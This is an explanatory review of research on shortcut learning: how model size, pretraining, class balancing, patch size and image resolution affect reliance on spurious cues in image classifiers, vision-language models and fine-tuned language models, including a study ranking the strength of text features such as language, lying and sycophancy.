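Pham and colleagues studied ordinary training because teams often don't know which examples belong to the rare groups. They varied the depth and width of several image networks (ResNet, VGG and MobileNet) and of the language model BERT. For ResNet and BERT, they also compared random starting weights with pretrained ones. They used Waterbirds, the blond-hair task and two other tasks. One was a second CelebA task, in which earrings are a shortcut for predicting lipstick. The other was MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which negation words such as "never" are a shortcut for the label "contradiction".

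When trained from random weights, larger models had about the same worst-group error as smaller ones. When trained from pretrained weights, larger models did steadily better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, but size made little difference on the two CelebA tasks. *The effects of scale on worst-group performance* (2022), a set of informal research notes, similarly reports that larger pretrained ResNets did slightly better on Waterbirds but not consistently better on CelebA, based on averages over 11 runs.

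Pham and colleagues write that a pretrained ResNet-152 had a worst-group error on Waterbirds "approximately 18.39%" lower than a ResNet-18, but they do not state whether this is a relative difference or one in percentage points. If the ResNet-18's error were 60%, the ResNet-152's would be about 49% under the first reading and about 42% under the second. They also used the same learning rate and other settings for every model size within a series, so tuning each model separately might have changed the trend.

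The two studies agree on models trained without upweighting. Sagawa and colleagues found high worst-group error at every size (last row of the table). Pham and colleagues also found high errors in the same kinds of model, though the errors fell slightly with size before levelling off. Small models relied on the shortcut too unless upweighting discouraged it. The larger models in the 2020 experiments mainly lost the benefit of upweighting.

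### Pretrained models and balanced classes

This does not explain why larger pretrained models sometimes did better. A plausible reason is that a large pretrained network already represents birds or sentence meaning more clearly, so relying on the core feature misclassifies fewer examples and leaves fewer to memorise.

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, tested pretrained models from 3.4 million to about 100 million parameters and also varied the balance between classes. The Waterbirds dataset, for example, has 3.3 landbirds for every waterbird. Balancing the classes requires only the ordinary labels, without the additional shortcut labels needed to balance the groups.

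When classes were balanced by a suitable method, larger models generally relied less on the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy improved by up to 12% for models that could fit all their training data and by up to 40% for models that could not. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, increasing model size made no difference or made results worse, especially on CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which mentions of identity groups are a shortcut for toxicity. When LaBonte and colleagues repeated Pham and colleagues' ResNet experiments with balanced classes, size helped much more on Waterbirds. On CelebA, balancing raised worst-group accuracy at every size but did not change the trend with size.

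The best way to balance the classes depends on which groups are rare. Showing the smaller class more often worked badly in long training runs on CelebA and CivilComments, probably because the models saw the same few exceptions so often that they memorised them. Discarding examples from the larger class worked well on CelebA, where the rare blond men belong to the smaller class and so all remain. It did harm on Waterbirds, because the larger class also contains a rare group. Only 184 training images show landbirds on water, and cutting the larger class by a factor of 3.3 leaves about 56 of them.

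Memorisation only partly explains why models rely on shortcuts. On Waterbirds and CelebA, pretrained models kept improving with size well past the size needed to fit every training example. The capacity to memorise allows a model to keep a shortcut, but whether it does also depends on its starting weights and the balance of its data.

Theoretical results are mixed too. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (Maity, Roy and colleagues, 2022) analysed ordinary training on two groups whose labels depend on the inputs in different ways. It concluded that overparameterisation always improves predictions for the smaller group in networks with fixed random hidden weights, but worsens them in plain linear models with little noise in the labels. These results apply only loosely to shortcuts, because the inputs of both groups have the same distribution and so no cue like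 a background distinguishes the groups.

### Shortcuts that win against a perfect core feature

Sagawa and colleagues' explanation assumes that the core feature is noisy, but in many tasks it isn't. In Waterbirds, for example, the bird itself determines the label. A model that used a perfect core feature would have nothing to memorise, so based on the number of memorised examples, we would expect it to ignore the shortcut.

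Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that a classifier can rely on a shortcut even when another feature predicts the label perfectly. Each input has 300 numbers. One equals the label exactly, and another is the shortcut, which matches the label 90% of the time but is ten times as large. The other 298 are noise. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples in the ordinary way. It fitted all of them, but on new data it was right about 90% of the time where the shortcut matched the label and only about 30% where it did not.

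The reason is again a preference for small weights. The shortcut's values are ten times as large as the core feature's, so a weight one tenth the size gives the same margin. The classifier then has to use noise to fit the exceptions, which it can do by adding up their noise patterns, each with the sign of its label. With d input dimensions, this raises each exception's margin in proportion to d but disturbs the other examples only in proportion to √d. With enough noise and few enough exceptions, the shortcut and noise together need smaller total weights than the perfect core feature would. Puli and colleagues proved that the max-margin classifier then relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature.

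A model can use noise to fit the exceptions even when it has fewer parameters than training examples, as here, with 300 weights and 1,000 examples. Many papers, including this one, call such a model "not overparameterised", but parameter count is a poor way to tell whether a model can memorise the examples that contradict a shortcut.

Puli and colleagues also tried loss functions that stop rewarding larger margins past a threshold, which encourages similar margins on all examples. In their linear task, a classifier with exactly equal margins and fewer weights than examples must use only the core feature. Their experiments supported this, and training with one such loss gave near-perfect test accuracy. Standard training does worse here because it keeps rewarding larger margins.

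Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, isolated the role of memorising more directly. They trained a linear classifier on data with a reliable core feature and a shortcut that was five times as large and matched the label in 90% of training examples. Without noise that could identify individual examples, the classifier first learned the shortcut and later moved to the core feature, because only the core feature could explain the exceptions. When they added such noise, the classifier memorised the exceptions and its training loss fell to zero, so training no longer moved it towards the core feature. They proved that, with enough data and noise dimensions, the classifier trained with noise follows the shortcut on new examples almost every time.

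### Memorisation and size in newer work

These proofs concern linear classifiers, but there is some evidence of the same process in a real image network. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tests a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. Switching off up to three of the channels with the largest weights or gradients changed training accuracy by as much as 12 percentage points on the rare groups, but by little more than two on the common ones. Test accuracy on the rare groups stayed relatively stable, which suggests that those channels had stored particular training images.

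Memorising explains only part of that network's errors, however. The network correctly classified 47.8% of landbirds on water in training and 35.7% in testing, compared with 69.6% and 57.0% of waterbirds on land. The gaps of 12 to 13 points between training and testing are consistent with memorisation, but the network got many of these exceptions wrong even in training. The pruning experiment by You and colleagues used a single network, so it does not show whether a larger one would store more exceptions.

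Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, examined how model size affects reliance on a shortcut under ordinary training. They kept an image's background, replaced the foreground with an unrelated one, and computed how strongly the model's output still varied with the original label. For example, if a truck replaces a boat against blue water and the output still leans towards "boat", the model is using the water.

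They began with linear regression on data whose labels depend linearly on the core feature. With more examples than inputs and no penalty on large weights, the model does not rely on the shortcut on average. A moderate penalty makes it rely on the shortcut, because using both features lets it predict the label with smaller weights. When there is enough data, the penalty that gives the lowest ordinary test loss is in a range where the model relies on the shortcut and does so more as the penalty increases. A team that tunes a model on ordinary test data would therefore tend to choose one that uses the shortcut.

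Bombari and Mondelli then proved that a very wide network with fixed random hidden weights behaves like linear regression with the penalty

effective penalty = (D/μ²) × (ν²/n + λ/p),

where D is the number of inputs, n the number of training examples, p the number of trainable parameters and λ the penalty that the team actually sets. μ and ν measure the linear and nonlinear parts of the neurons' response. Even if λ is zero, the term with ν remains, so the wide network relies on the shortcut where an unpenalised linear model would not. In simulations with 800 inputs and 2,000 examples, a common nonlinear neuron gave an effective penalty of about 0.05 and clear reliance on the shortcut. An almost linear neuron gave about 0.005 and almost none.

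The formula also implies that further widening makes little difference once p is much larger than n, because only λ/p still depends on width, and that term is zero without a penalty. This is consistent with Pham and colleagues' flat results for networks trained from random weights. The formula can't explain the gains from larger pretrained models, because a network with fixed hidden weights does not learn better features as it grows.

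### Pilots that are too small to memorise

A pilot model that cannot memorise exceptions may appear not to use a shortcut that the full-scale model will use. Suppose a team upweights the blond men in CelebA and trains the network of width 1 as a pilot. Its worst-group error would be 25.6%, compared with more than 50% under ordinary training, so upweighting would seem to help. If the team then trained the large network in the same way, the worst-group error would be above 60%. The team would have correctly identified the shortcut from the pilot but wrongly concluded that upweighting would reduce the large network's reliance on it.

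The small networks in these experiments revealed the shortcut under ordinary training, so it makes sense to look for shortcuts first by training a small network in the ordinary way. This can miss a shortcut, since Bombari and Mondelli's unpenalised linear model doesn't rely on one that a wide network would use. For testing a repair, subsampling is safer than upweighting if the full-scale model will be able to fit all its data, though subsampling can discard a lot of useful data.

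A team can check for this problem by comparing training and test accuracy on the exceptions. A pilot that still gets many exceptions wrong in training may not reliably predict the behavior of a full-scale model that will fit all of them. To make the pilot more like the full-scale model, the team could widen it until it also fits the exceptions, or train it on fewer examples with the same share of exceptions, provided that enough exceptions remain.

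A small pretrained pilot model on Waterbirds or MultiNLI, by contrast, would probably exaggerate how much a larger one relies on the shortcut. Even the largest BERT model that LaBonte and colleagues trained did not fit all of MultiNLI after 20 passes through the data, and its worst-group accuracy was much higher than that of the smaller models. A language model that sees most of its training text only once has even less opportunity to memorise exceptions, so the CelebA result is probably a poor guide to how its use of shortcuts changes with size.

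## Do large vision models drop the shortcuts that small ones use?

Waterbirds and CelebA each have one known shortcut. The largest vision models train on millions or billions of ordinary photographs, which contain many shortcuts, and nobody has a complete list of them. The best studied is texture. Ordinary networks tend to classify an object by its surface pattern, such as fur or bark, while people go by its shape. Texture works on most photographs but fails on drawings, toys and objects made of unusual materials. Some of the largest models rely on texture much less than earlier models did, which is the best-known evidence that larger models drop a shortcut.

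### The shape-texture test

The standard cue-conflict test for texture uses style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another. The cat with an elephant's skin is one of the results. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, used a set of 1,280 such images, which combine 160 pictures of objects with 48 textures. The model assigns each image to one of 16 classes. Researchers then ignore every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture, and compute

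shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

A model that gives 300 shape answers, 500 texture answers and 200 answers that match neither has a shape bias of 300/800, or 37.5%, because the score excludes the 200 other answers.

In 2019, most networks had a shape bias of 20–30%, while people scored 96%. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) introduced ViT-22B, a vision transformer with more than five times as many parameters as the largest earlier one. After further training on ImageNet, one version reached a shape bias of 87%, the highest of any vision model at the time.

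Larger models also did better on unusual photographs. Djolonga and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of ViT-22B and of smaller related models, and tested it on ImageNet and two harder datasets. ObjectNet contains photographs of objects from varied viewpoints and against varied backgrounds, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that an older network, ResNet-50, misclassified.

| Model | Parameters | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
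|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ViT-B/16 | 86 million | 84.2% | 56.0% | 52.7% |
| ViT-L/16 | 307 million | 86.7% | 63.8% | 68.0% |
| ViT-G/14 | 1.8 billion | 89.0% | 69.6% | 78.8% |
| ViT-e/14 | 3.9 billion | 89.3% | 71.5% | 81.6% |
| ViT-22B | 21.7 billion | 89.5% | 74.3% | 83.8% |

ViT-e and ViT-22B trained on the same collection of about four billion images, so the last two rows differ mainly in model size. The larger model gained only 0.25 percentage points on ImageNet but 2.8 on ObjectNet. Size seems to help with unusual photographs even after accuracy on ordinary ones has levelled off. But ObjectNet changes both the viewpoint and the background, so the gain does not show which shortcut the larger model relies on less.

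### Data, patches and parameters

The rise in shape bias is harder to attribute to size, because the networks that scored 20–30% were trained only on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million images, while ViT-22B was trained on about 3,000 times as many. Whether size helps at all can depend on the amount of training data. Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested vision transformers on photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage. Larger models did no better than smaller ones when trained only on ImageNet, but accuracy rose steadily with size among models first trained on 300 million images.

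The same models behaved differently on the cue-conflict images, where the number of correct shape answers depended more on patch size than on model size. Larger ResNets were not consistently better, even after training on 300 million images.

*Exploring Corruption Robustness* (Morrison, Gilby and colleagues, 2021) compared 20 networks and reported no relationship between shape bias and the number of parameters. That is true across all the networks pooled together. VGG-16, an older design with 138 million parameters, had the lowest shape bias (16%), while the smallest vision transformer, with five million, had 29%. But in the paper's own figures, shape bias clearly rises with size within each family of vision transformers. In the DeiT family, it rose from 29% to 38% to 42% as parameters increased from 5 to 22 to 86 million. In the Swin family, it rose from 25% at 28 million parameters to 40%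 at 197 million. Size probably does have some effect, but the differences between designs are about as large. A team that runs a pilot on a network from a different family could therefore easily misjudge how much its final model will rely on texture.

Patch size can change a model's shape bias without any change in its weights. For *FlexiViT* (2022), Beyer, Izmailov and colleagues trained a single vision transformer to work with patches from 8 to 48 pixels wide. Its shape bias was higher with larger patches, mainly because it gave fewer texture answers, not more shape answers. In an invented example, if shape answers stay at 30% of all images while texture answers fall from 50% to 30%, shape bias rises from 37.5% to 50%, even though the model is no better at recognising shapes.

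ViT-22B's patches are only 14 pixels wide, so large patches do not explain its 87%. Large patches could still distort a pilot's results, because teams often use them to save money. A standard "base"-size vision transformer needs about 18 times less computation per image with 32-pixel patches than with 8-pixel ones, and has almost the same number of parameters. A pilot model with large patches would probably rely less on texture than a full-scale model with small patches, so the team might wrongly conclude that texture is not a problem in its data.

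### Blurring the test images

More recent results further weaken the link between size and shape bias. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, slightly blurred the test images they gave to OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a model trained on about two billion captioned images. They did not train the model further.

| Classifier | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered images | Agreement with people's errors |
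|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 96% | 72% | 0.43 |
| ViT-22B | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 | 60% | 78% | 0.28 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, blurred images | 96% | 72% | 0.37 |

The accuracy figures cover 17 sets of distorted or restyled images. The last column measures how closely a classifier and a person agree on which images they get wrong, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

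Blurring an image removes fine detail, and most of the texture with it, so the model has to rely on shape. Wolff and colleagues use this to explain the shape-bias score of Imagen, an image generator that other researchers had turned into a classifier in 2023. Imagen first shrinks every image to 64 × 64 pixels, which also removes fine detail. Shrinking the images in the same way raised OpenCLIP's shape bias from 60% to 91%. The researchers who tested Imagen in 2023 had suggested a different explanation, that learning to generate images might lead a model to use shape.

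Blurring worked on small networks too. ResNet-101, a standard network with about 45 million parameters, reached a shape bias of 80%, close to ViT-22B's score with about 1/500 of the parameters. These networks evidently encode shape well enough to classify by it, but they use texture more when both are available. A low shape bias in a small model therefore does not mean the model is too small to learn shapes.

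This also suggests that a pilot could miss a shortcut because its training images are too small. Teams often train pilots on small images to reduce computation. A pilot trained only on 64 × 64 pixel images cannot learn to rely on details that shrinking has removed, but a full-scale model trained on larger versions of the same photographs can. Wolff and colleagues blurred only the test images, so they did not test this directly.

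The score has other weaknesses. It counts only answers that match one of the cues, so a model can reach a high shape bias by recognising a few images by their shape and giving answers that match neither cue for the rest. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) adds that style transfer sometimes carries over outlines along with the texture. For example, a cat whose surface comes from a picture of clocks might contain recognisable dials, and a model that answers "clock" could be going by their shape. A team comparing a pilot with a larger model should report shape and texture answers separately, and test both models on images of the same resolution.

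### Where models look and where people look

A large model that relies less on texture may rely more on something else. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) looked for this by comparing models with people.

The human data came from ClickMe, an online game in which players teach a network to recognise an object by marking the parts of the image that matter. Different players marked much the same parts. An earlier summary of this work, *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (Linsley and Serre, 2023), reports that people recognised animals mainly by their faces and cars by their wheels and headlights.

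For each model, the researchers calculated how much a tiny change to each pixel would change the score for the model's chosen class. They smoothed the result into a map and measured its correlation with the human map of the same image. They then averaged these correlations over many images to measure how closely each model agreed with people.

Among less accurate models, agreement with the human maps rose with accuracy on ImageNet. It peaked at a ResNet that captured about half of the variation in those maps, and fell steeply among more accurate models. Linsley and colleagues attribute the fall to features that people do not use, such as background textures, overall image statistics and labels in the picture. Their examples include vision transformers that responded to watermarks. Linsley and Serre describe a vision transformer that recognised a hare by the grass around it, while people looked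 at the hare's head.

If this is right, better models replace some shortcuts with others, and a pilot model might never learn the ones that matter at full scale. For example, a weak model might not learn to use a watermark, because watermarks are small and faint. But the evidence has several gaps.

The trend is with accuracy, not size. More accurate models also have newer designs, more training data and better training methods. In a parallel comparison with recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys, Linsley and colleagues found that the number of parameters did not explain the differences among the more accurate models.

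The maps are also an imperfect guide to what a model uses. They show how the output responds to tiny changes, but a model can depend heavily on a region where a tiny change makes no difference. For example, if either of two headlights is enough to identify a car, a small change to one may barely affect the output.

A feature that people ignore can also be reliable. A model that identifies a bird by the pattern on its wing, where most players marked the head, would agree poorly with people even though it used no shortcut. A model can also agree well with people and still rely on shortcuts. The ResNet with the best agreement had gone through adversarial training, which uses images with tiny changes designed to cause mistakes. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared 89 models on images in which the usual misleading cues were strong and images in which they were weak. Given their accuracy when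 the cues were strong, adversarially trained ResNets did worse than any other type of model when the cues were weak. So the kind of training that produced the most human-like maps also seems to have made networks depend more on spurious features.

The watermark and grass examples show that accurate models can respond to shortcuts. To find out whether larger models rely on them more, researchers would have to remove those cues from the images and measure how the answers change at each model size.

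### Misleading details in everyday photographs

SpuriVerse comes closer to such a test. It contains 124 patterns that can mislead vision-language models, which answer questions about images. For example, a model may answer that it is raining because a person has an umbrella, even though the sun is out, or that someone walking with ski poles is skiing.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) started from 11,225 questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly on existing tests. GPT-4o picked out 1,717 errors that a misleading cue might explain, and human reviewers accepted 194 of them. For each of these, an image generator produced ten images with the cue and ten without it. Yang and colleagues kept 124 of the 194, those where the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more.

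They tested 15 models on the 124 original photographs, the 1,240 generated images with the cue and 1,240 ordinary questions. Two families included models of different published sizes:

| Model | Original photographs | Generated images with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion | 31.5% | 38.1% | 78.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 33.9% | 42.8% | 79.8% |
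| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

The larger Llama model did better on ordinary questions but worse when there was a misleading cue. The larger Qwen model did slightly better on the original photographs and about equally well on the generated images. These differences are small. On the original photographs, the two Llama models are only eight correct answers apart and the two Qwen models five. When Yang and colleagues retested the smaller Llama model for another experiment, it scored 29.8% on the generated images, almost 13 points lower than before. That drop is much bigger than the difference between the two sizes, so these results do not show that size helps or harms.

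GPT-4o scored 47.0% on the generated images, against 23.4% for GPT-4o mini, which is presumably much smaller. On the original photographs GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o mini (15.3% against 21.8%), but this comparison is unfair because Yang and colleagues had chosen those photographs from GPT-4o's mistakes. That selection also makes it less surprising that all 15 models scored below random guessing on the photographs, though their low scores do show that models from different developers share many of GPT-4o's weaknesses.

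The models seem to have made many of these errors even though they could use the relevant feature, as with the blurred images. When the researchers warned the models about misleading features and asked them to describe these before answering, GPT-4o's accuracy on the original photographs rose from 16% to 42%, and the smaller Llama model's rose from 35% to 50%. Accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed.

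Further training had a larger effect. After the smaller Llama model was trained on generated images for some of the patterns, its accuracy on photographs with other patterns rose from 42% to 80%. Practice on some shortcuts helped with others, which is encouraging for a team that cannot list every shortcut. However, the model's accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 73% to 57%. It may partly have learned to avoid whichever answer looked most obvious. The newest models in this study date from the first half of 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to today's best models.

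### Objects on the wrong background

Backgrounds are easier to manipulate than the cues in SpuriVerse. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) built the Hard-Spurious-ImageNet dataset by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and filling the holes with matching scenery. They then pasted each object back at one of three sizes, in the centre or a corner, on either its own background or a random one.

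Networks depended more on the background when objects were smaller, so the size of the test objects affects how robust a network appears. ConvNeXt-Base, the best of the five networks in the main comparison, classified 80% of objects correctly when they were centred, filled a quarter of the image and had their own background. Its accuracy fell to 67% when the background was random. When objects filled only a sixteenth of the image, its accuracy was 60% on their own background and 20% on a random one.

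Accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor guide to these results. ResNet-50 was the least accurate of the five networks on ordinary photographs (80%) but the second most accurate on small central objects with random backgrounds (12%). Hiera scored 84% on ordinary photographs but under 5% on the small objects. The networks differ in design and training, and Fatima and colleagues did not compare several sizes of one design, so their results provide little evidence about the effect of size.

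They did compare two training recipes on the same network, ResNet-50. Compared with the simpler recipe, a modern one that randomly alters and mixes the training images raised accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76% to 80%. When the largest objects were placed in a corner, accuracy rose from 64% to 68% on their own backgrounds but fell from 47% to 36% on random ones. A team that used the simpler recipe for its pilot and the modern one for its full-scale run would see the background shortcut grow even if the two models were the same size.

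### CLIP and unusual animal photographs

CLIP models are trained on huge, varied collections of images to match each image with its caption, and they can classify a photograph by choosing the class name that fits it best. The CounterAnimals dataset tests whether models trained on such varied data still rely on backgrounds. It divides real animal photographs into a "common" set with usual backgrounds and a "counter" set with unusual ones. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that every CLIP model it tested was at least five percentage points less accurate on the counter set.

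Backgrounds cause only part of this gap. The same paper used a method that separates the animal from its surroundings before classification. If backgrounds caused the gap, this should have narrowed it, but the gap stayed at about ten points for one large model and about six for another. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) traces most of the lost accuracy to other differences between the two sets, such as the viewpoint, the animal's size in the picture and confusion between similar species. A comparison of CLIP models of different sizes on CounterAnimals would therefore measure general skill at recognising animals as well as reliance on backgrounds.

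*From What to How* (2025) gives more direct evidence on size. It searched inside CLIP models for components that contributed unexpectedly strongly to a class, and found more than 220 failures. These involved spurious visual cues, words with two meanings (such as "crane"), or writing in the image. The paper then measured how well each model could tell real members of a class from images that merely contained the misleading cue. Larger CLIP models consistently did better, but they were also better at telling the class from unrelated classes, so some of the improvement may come from better recognition in general.

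The same paper found that CLIP handled spurious visual cues better than ordinary classifiers did, but handled ambiguous words and writing in images much worse. Training on captions rewards a model for connecting written words with what a picture shows, which training on class labels alone mostly does not do. A small classifier trained on labels would therefore be a poor guide to the shortcuts of a large model trained on captions, while a small CLIP model could reveal the problem with writing in images.

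### The same classes cause trouble across models

A pilot that exaggerates a shortcut can still be useful if it points to the right part of the data. *Spuriosity Rankings* offers some evidence that it might. For each ImageNet class, the paper measured how much a model's accuracy dropped from images with strong spurious cues to images with weak ones. Some classes had far larger drops than others, and they were largely the same classes in different models. The average correlation between two models was 0.69, so one model's drops account for about half of the variation in another's.

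The 89 models differed in design and training as well as in size, which makes this agreement more impressive. But two models can lose accuracy on the same class for different reasons, and images without the usual cues may simply be harder to recognise. A team could use a small model to choose classes to examine, then edit their images to find out which cue is responsible. Since the agreement accounts for only half of the variation, the team also has reason to check some classes where the small model does well.

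## Do language models of different sizes prefer the same features?

Researchers can compare models more cleanly on text than on photographs, because they can produce passages with any combination of two features. They can train a model on passages where the two features coincide, then test which one it follows when the features conflict.

A 2026 research project ran this test on 37 text features. The researchers used the results to calculate each feature's strength, a score that predicts which of two coinciding features a model will follow. If the scores are similar in small and large models, a pilot with a small model can show which shortcut a large model would prefer.

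### Spanish code and English prose

Researchers trained a model to tell code from prose using data in which all the code was in Spanish and all the prose was in English. Language therefore predicted the label as well as the presence of code did. When they tested the model on the two combinations missing from training, Spanish prose and English code, it classified them by language.

Most of the experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, an openly available language model with 1.7 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a passage and asked whether it belonged to category X or Y. In one version, the researchers fine-tuned the model, continuing its training on the new examples and letting all its parameters change. In another, they left the model unchanged and trained only a linear probe on its internal activity, averaged over the passage.

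They measured a model's preference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two labels' probabilities. As an invented example, suppose a model favours the label that fits the language by 6 on Spanish prose and by 4 on English code. Its margin for language is the average, 5, or odds of about 150 to 1.

The 37 features ranged from capital letters, a particular emoji and the passive voice to lying, harmful advice and sycophancy (here, going along with a user's false claim). The researchers could build all four combinations for 663 of the 666 possible pairs. They trained on each of these pairs in both directions, for example on Spanish code against English prose and then on English code against Spanish prose, for a total of 1,326 contests.

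Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each had the right two features. Both classes covered the same topics. Differences in passage length predicted the winning feature little better than chance (0.53), and topic did no better than chance (0.50), so neither explains the results.

### One score per feature

The scores work like chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of a game:

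margin for feature A over feature B ≈ strength of A − strength of B

To test this formula, the researchers left out one pair at a time, calculated the strengths from all the others and predicted the missing result. They picked the right winner for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. The predictions accounted for 74% of the variation in the fine-tuning margins and 85% in the probe margins. When fine-tuned models preferred feature A to B and B to C, they also preferred A to C 98.4% of the time.

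Both features in a contest match the label perfectly in training, so neither is more predictive. Feature strength is therefore close to what Hermann and colleagues called availability, measured for one model and one training method.

The strongest features included language and leetspeak, a spelling that replaces some letters with digits ("l4ngu4g3"). Both affect the whole passage. The weakest included lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and references to being an AI. In one contest, a model was trained on data where emotional passages contained lies and flat ones were true. It was then tested on a flat passage in which every sentence was false, including a claim that clockwork engines beneath the Atlantic drive the tides. The model gave the label for flat, truthful text odds of about 270 to 1 (a log-odds of 5.6).

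A lie detector is therefore likely to learn almost any other feature that coincides with lying in its training data.

### From 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters

The researchers repeated 100 of the contests on four other models and compared the rankings of features with the ranking from Qwen3-1.7B. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. With probes it was 0.98 to 0.99 for all four models. With fine-tuning, agreement was lower:

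| Model | Size relative to Qwen3-1.7B | Rank correlation, fine-tuning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | about 5 times | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-32B | about 19 times | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 5 times | 0.86 |
| OLMo-2-7B | about 4 times | 0.87 |

The probe results look better for pilots than they are, because probes measure something simpler than what a model learns in training. Suppose that each feature shifts the model's average internal activity in its own direction, by a vector a for language and b for code. Spanish code then lies at (a + b)/2 from the midpoint of the two training classes and English prose at −(a + b)/2, so a simple probe separates the classes along a + b. Spanish prose lies at (a − b)/2. Its score on the probe is

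(a + b) · (a − b)/2 = (|a|² − |b|²)/2,

which is positive if language shifts the activity more than code does. The probe therefore follows whichever feature causes the larger shift, and in the experiments the size of the shift did predict probe strength well. A correlation of 0.98 means that pretrained models of different sizes encode these features with similar relative prominence.

Fine-tuning is the case that matters for a pilot run, because a full-scale run changes the model's parameters, and training determines which of its encoded features the model uses. The size of a feature's shift predicted fine-tuning strength much less well. A single planted word or a fixed opening sentence was far stronger in fine-tuning than its small effect on average activity would suggest. Even within Qwen3-1.7B, the fine-tuning and probe rankings correlated at only 0.63, less than the rankings from fine-tuned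 models of different sizes did with each other. A team that wants to predict what a large model will learn in fine-tuning would therefore do better to fine-tune a small model than to probe a large one.

If feature strengths are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.82 implies that about one pair of features in five has a different winner at 32 billion parameters than at 1.7 billion. At 0.92, it would be about one in eight. Most of these pairs would have similar strengths, so a small change could reverse their order. Some reversals are probably due to chance, since retraining the same model on the same data sometimes changed the winner when two features were close in strength.

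Within the Qwen3 family, agreement was lower for the larger of the two models, as one would expect if preferences change gradually with size. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and the uncertainty ranges are wide. With 100 contests, each of the 37 features appears in only five or six on average.

The project's author also reports that AI tools did most of the work. The author did not review the code in detail and only spot-checked the generated passages, which are the author's biggest concern. The author thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being right. The write-up is also inconsistent about whether the comparison between models used all 37 features or an earlier set of 21.

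### Does the ranking apply beyond classifiers?

The researchers also tested whether these preferences affect a language model's behaviour, using the earlier set of 21 features. They trained models to respond differently to the two classes of passage, for example cheerfully to one and gloomily to the other. In about 90% of cases where the features in a pair had clearly different strengths, the behaviour followed the one the classifier had preferred. The result was almost the same when the models learned from pairs of better and worse answers instead of from examples to imitate. Refusals followed the classifier's preferred feature about as often, and expressions of caution did so about 80% of the time.

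So a pilot that only sorts passages into two classes may reveal the cue that would trigger an unwanted behaviour. But all these models were already pretrained, so the experiments are a better guide to fine-tuning a large pretrained model than to training one from random parameters.

### Where the ranking changes

The features most relevant to safety gained strength in a larger model, a fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B with 27 billion parameters. Harmful advice became much more competitive against other features, while lying, sycophancy and references to being an AI gained less and mostly remained weak. A small pilot could therefore exaggerate how easily a shortcut displaces harmfulness in a larger model, but its results for lying would probably be more reliable.

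The direction of the correlation can also change which feature a model relies on. A model trained on confident, happy passages against hedged, sad ones learned to use mood. After training on confident, sad passages against hedged, happy ones, it used confidence. A single score per feature can't account for this. The researchers found similar reversals for a few other pairs, including sycophancy against hedging, and could not explain them. A team would do better to fine-tune a small model on its own data than to rely on a published list of feature strengths.

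Real training data usually contain more than two coinciding features. When the researchers used six at once, the fine-tuning and probing results agreed less, by an amount that depended on the layer probed, and the ranking from pairs of features did not carry over straightforwardly. When features were of similar strength, the model gave nearly every passage the same label in about 40% of fine-tuning runs, using neither feature. A pilot with this outcome provides little evidence about which shortcut a larger model would learn.

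### Repairs that depend on size or on the amount of data

A team that finds a shortcut can try to make the intended feature more prominent, for example by naming it in the prompt and telling the model to ignore everything else. This usually moved fine-tuned models towards the named feature, and at 27 billion parameters it worked well even for lying. A team that pilots this fix on a small model might therefore underestimate how well it works at full scale.

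Another method is to add counterexamples, such as English code labeled as code. The researchers report that the number of counterexamples mattered, not their share of the training set. If this holds for larger datasets, a pilot with a tenth of the data and the same share of counterexamples would make the method look less effective than it would be in the full run. With 1% counterexamples, a pilot with 1,000 examples has ten, and a full run with 10,000 has a hundred.

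They also included one of the missing combinations in full and tested on the other. This shifted nearly every contest towards the intended feature by 10 to 20, and models classified the remaining combination correctly in 69% of cases. The method consistently failed when the shortcut's strength exceeded the intended feature's by more than about 12.7. Most failures involved lying and other features relevant to safety, which a team would most want a model to learn.

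Making the weaker feature more extreme, for example by replacing a passage that contains one lie with one made entirely of lies, helped less. It moved fine-tuned models by about 3.7 on average, which was enough to change which feature won in 58% of the closest contests, but not where one feature was much stronger.

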